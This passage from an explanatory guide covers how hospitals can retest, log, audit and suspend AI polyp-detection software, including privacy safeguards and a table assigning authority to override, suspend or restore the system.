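After each update, staff can repeat part of the test with the method used by Troya and colleagues, who sent recorded videos from a laptop into the detector through a video converter and captured the boxes it drew. A hospital that keeps a fixed set of labelled videos can compare the old and new versions on the same polyps, including difficult ones. When the equipment changes, the hospital needs new recordings, because those made with an old processor can't be used to test a new one.

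Monitoring for decline doesn't work if the hospital doesn't know that the software has changed. An FDA-approved change control plan may let the manufacturer install a retrained model without a new submission, so the purchase contract should require notice of every update and a way to return to the previous version.

### Keeping the evidence

For each procedure, the log should contain the software version, the equipment and its settings, the outputs with their times, and any override. It should also keep the alarms from a run-time monitor, since a gradual rise in their number over months won't be visible in any single frame.

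The hospital also needs to keep some video, because nobody can audit an outline without seeing the image it was drawn on. An hour of video at 10 megabits a second takes up 4.5 gigabytes. Keeping 2,000 one-hour procedures would take 9 terabytes, but keeping only the five audited each week would take about 1.2 terabytes a year. The hospital should save the video as the model received it, because heavy compression afterwards could hide the blur or noise that caused an error.

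To protect patients' privacy, staff should remove names and dates from the images and delete frames recorded before the camera enters the body, because they may show faces. They should also encrypt the files, limit who can open them and set a deletion date. If an auditor might need to trace a case back to the patient, staff should store the key linking the two in a separate system.

### Who can switch it off

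Schabacker urged hospitals to settle who has the authority to intervene before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes an immediate override, a suspension across a unit and a decision to resume use. One way to assign them would be:

| Decision | Who could make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore or switch off the output | The clinician doing the procedure | At any moment, without giving a reason |
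| Suspend the system in every room | A named senior clinician, with a deputy always on call | The audit crosses its limit, or a serious error could recur |
| Restore it | A clinician and an engineer together | The cause is known and the system has passed the local test again |

Whoever suspends the system shouldn't need the manufacturer's agreement or proof of the cause, because an investigation can take months. Restoring the system should be harder than suspending it, because otherwise a faulty system could go back into use after a restart that makes the screen look normal.

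Suspension also has to be practical. If staff have forgotten how to work without the software, or the schedule depends on the time it saves, the named clinician will be reluctant to suspend it. Regular practice without the software, as recommended for polyp detectors, keeps suspension practical. Some drills should include switching the software off partway through a simulated procedure, so that the team has to find the anatomy again from the plain video.
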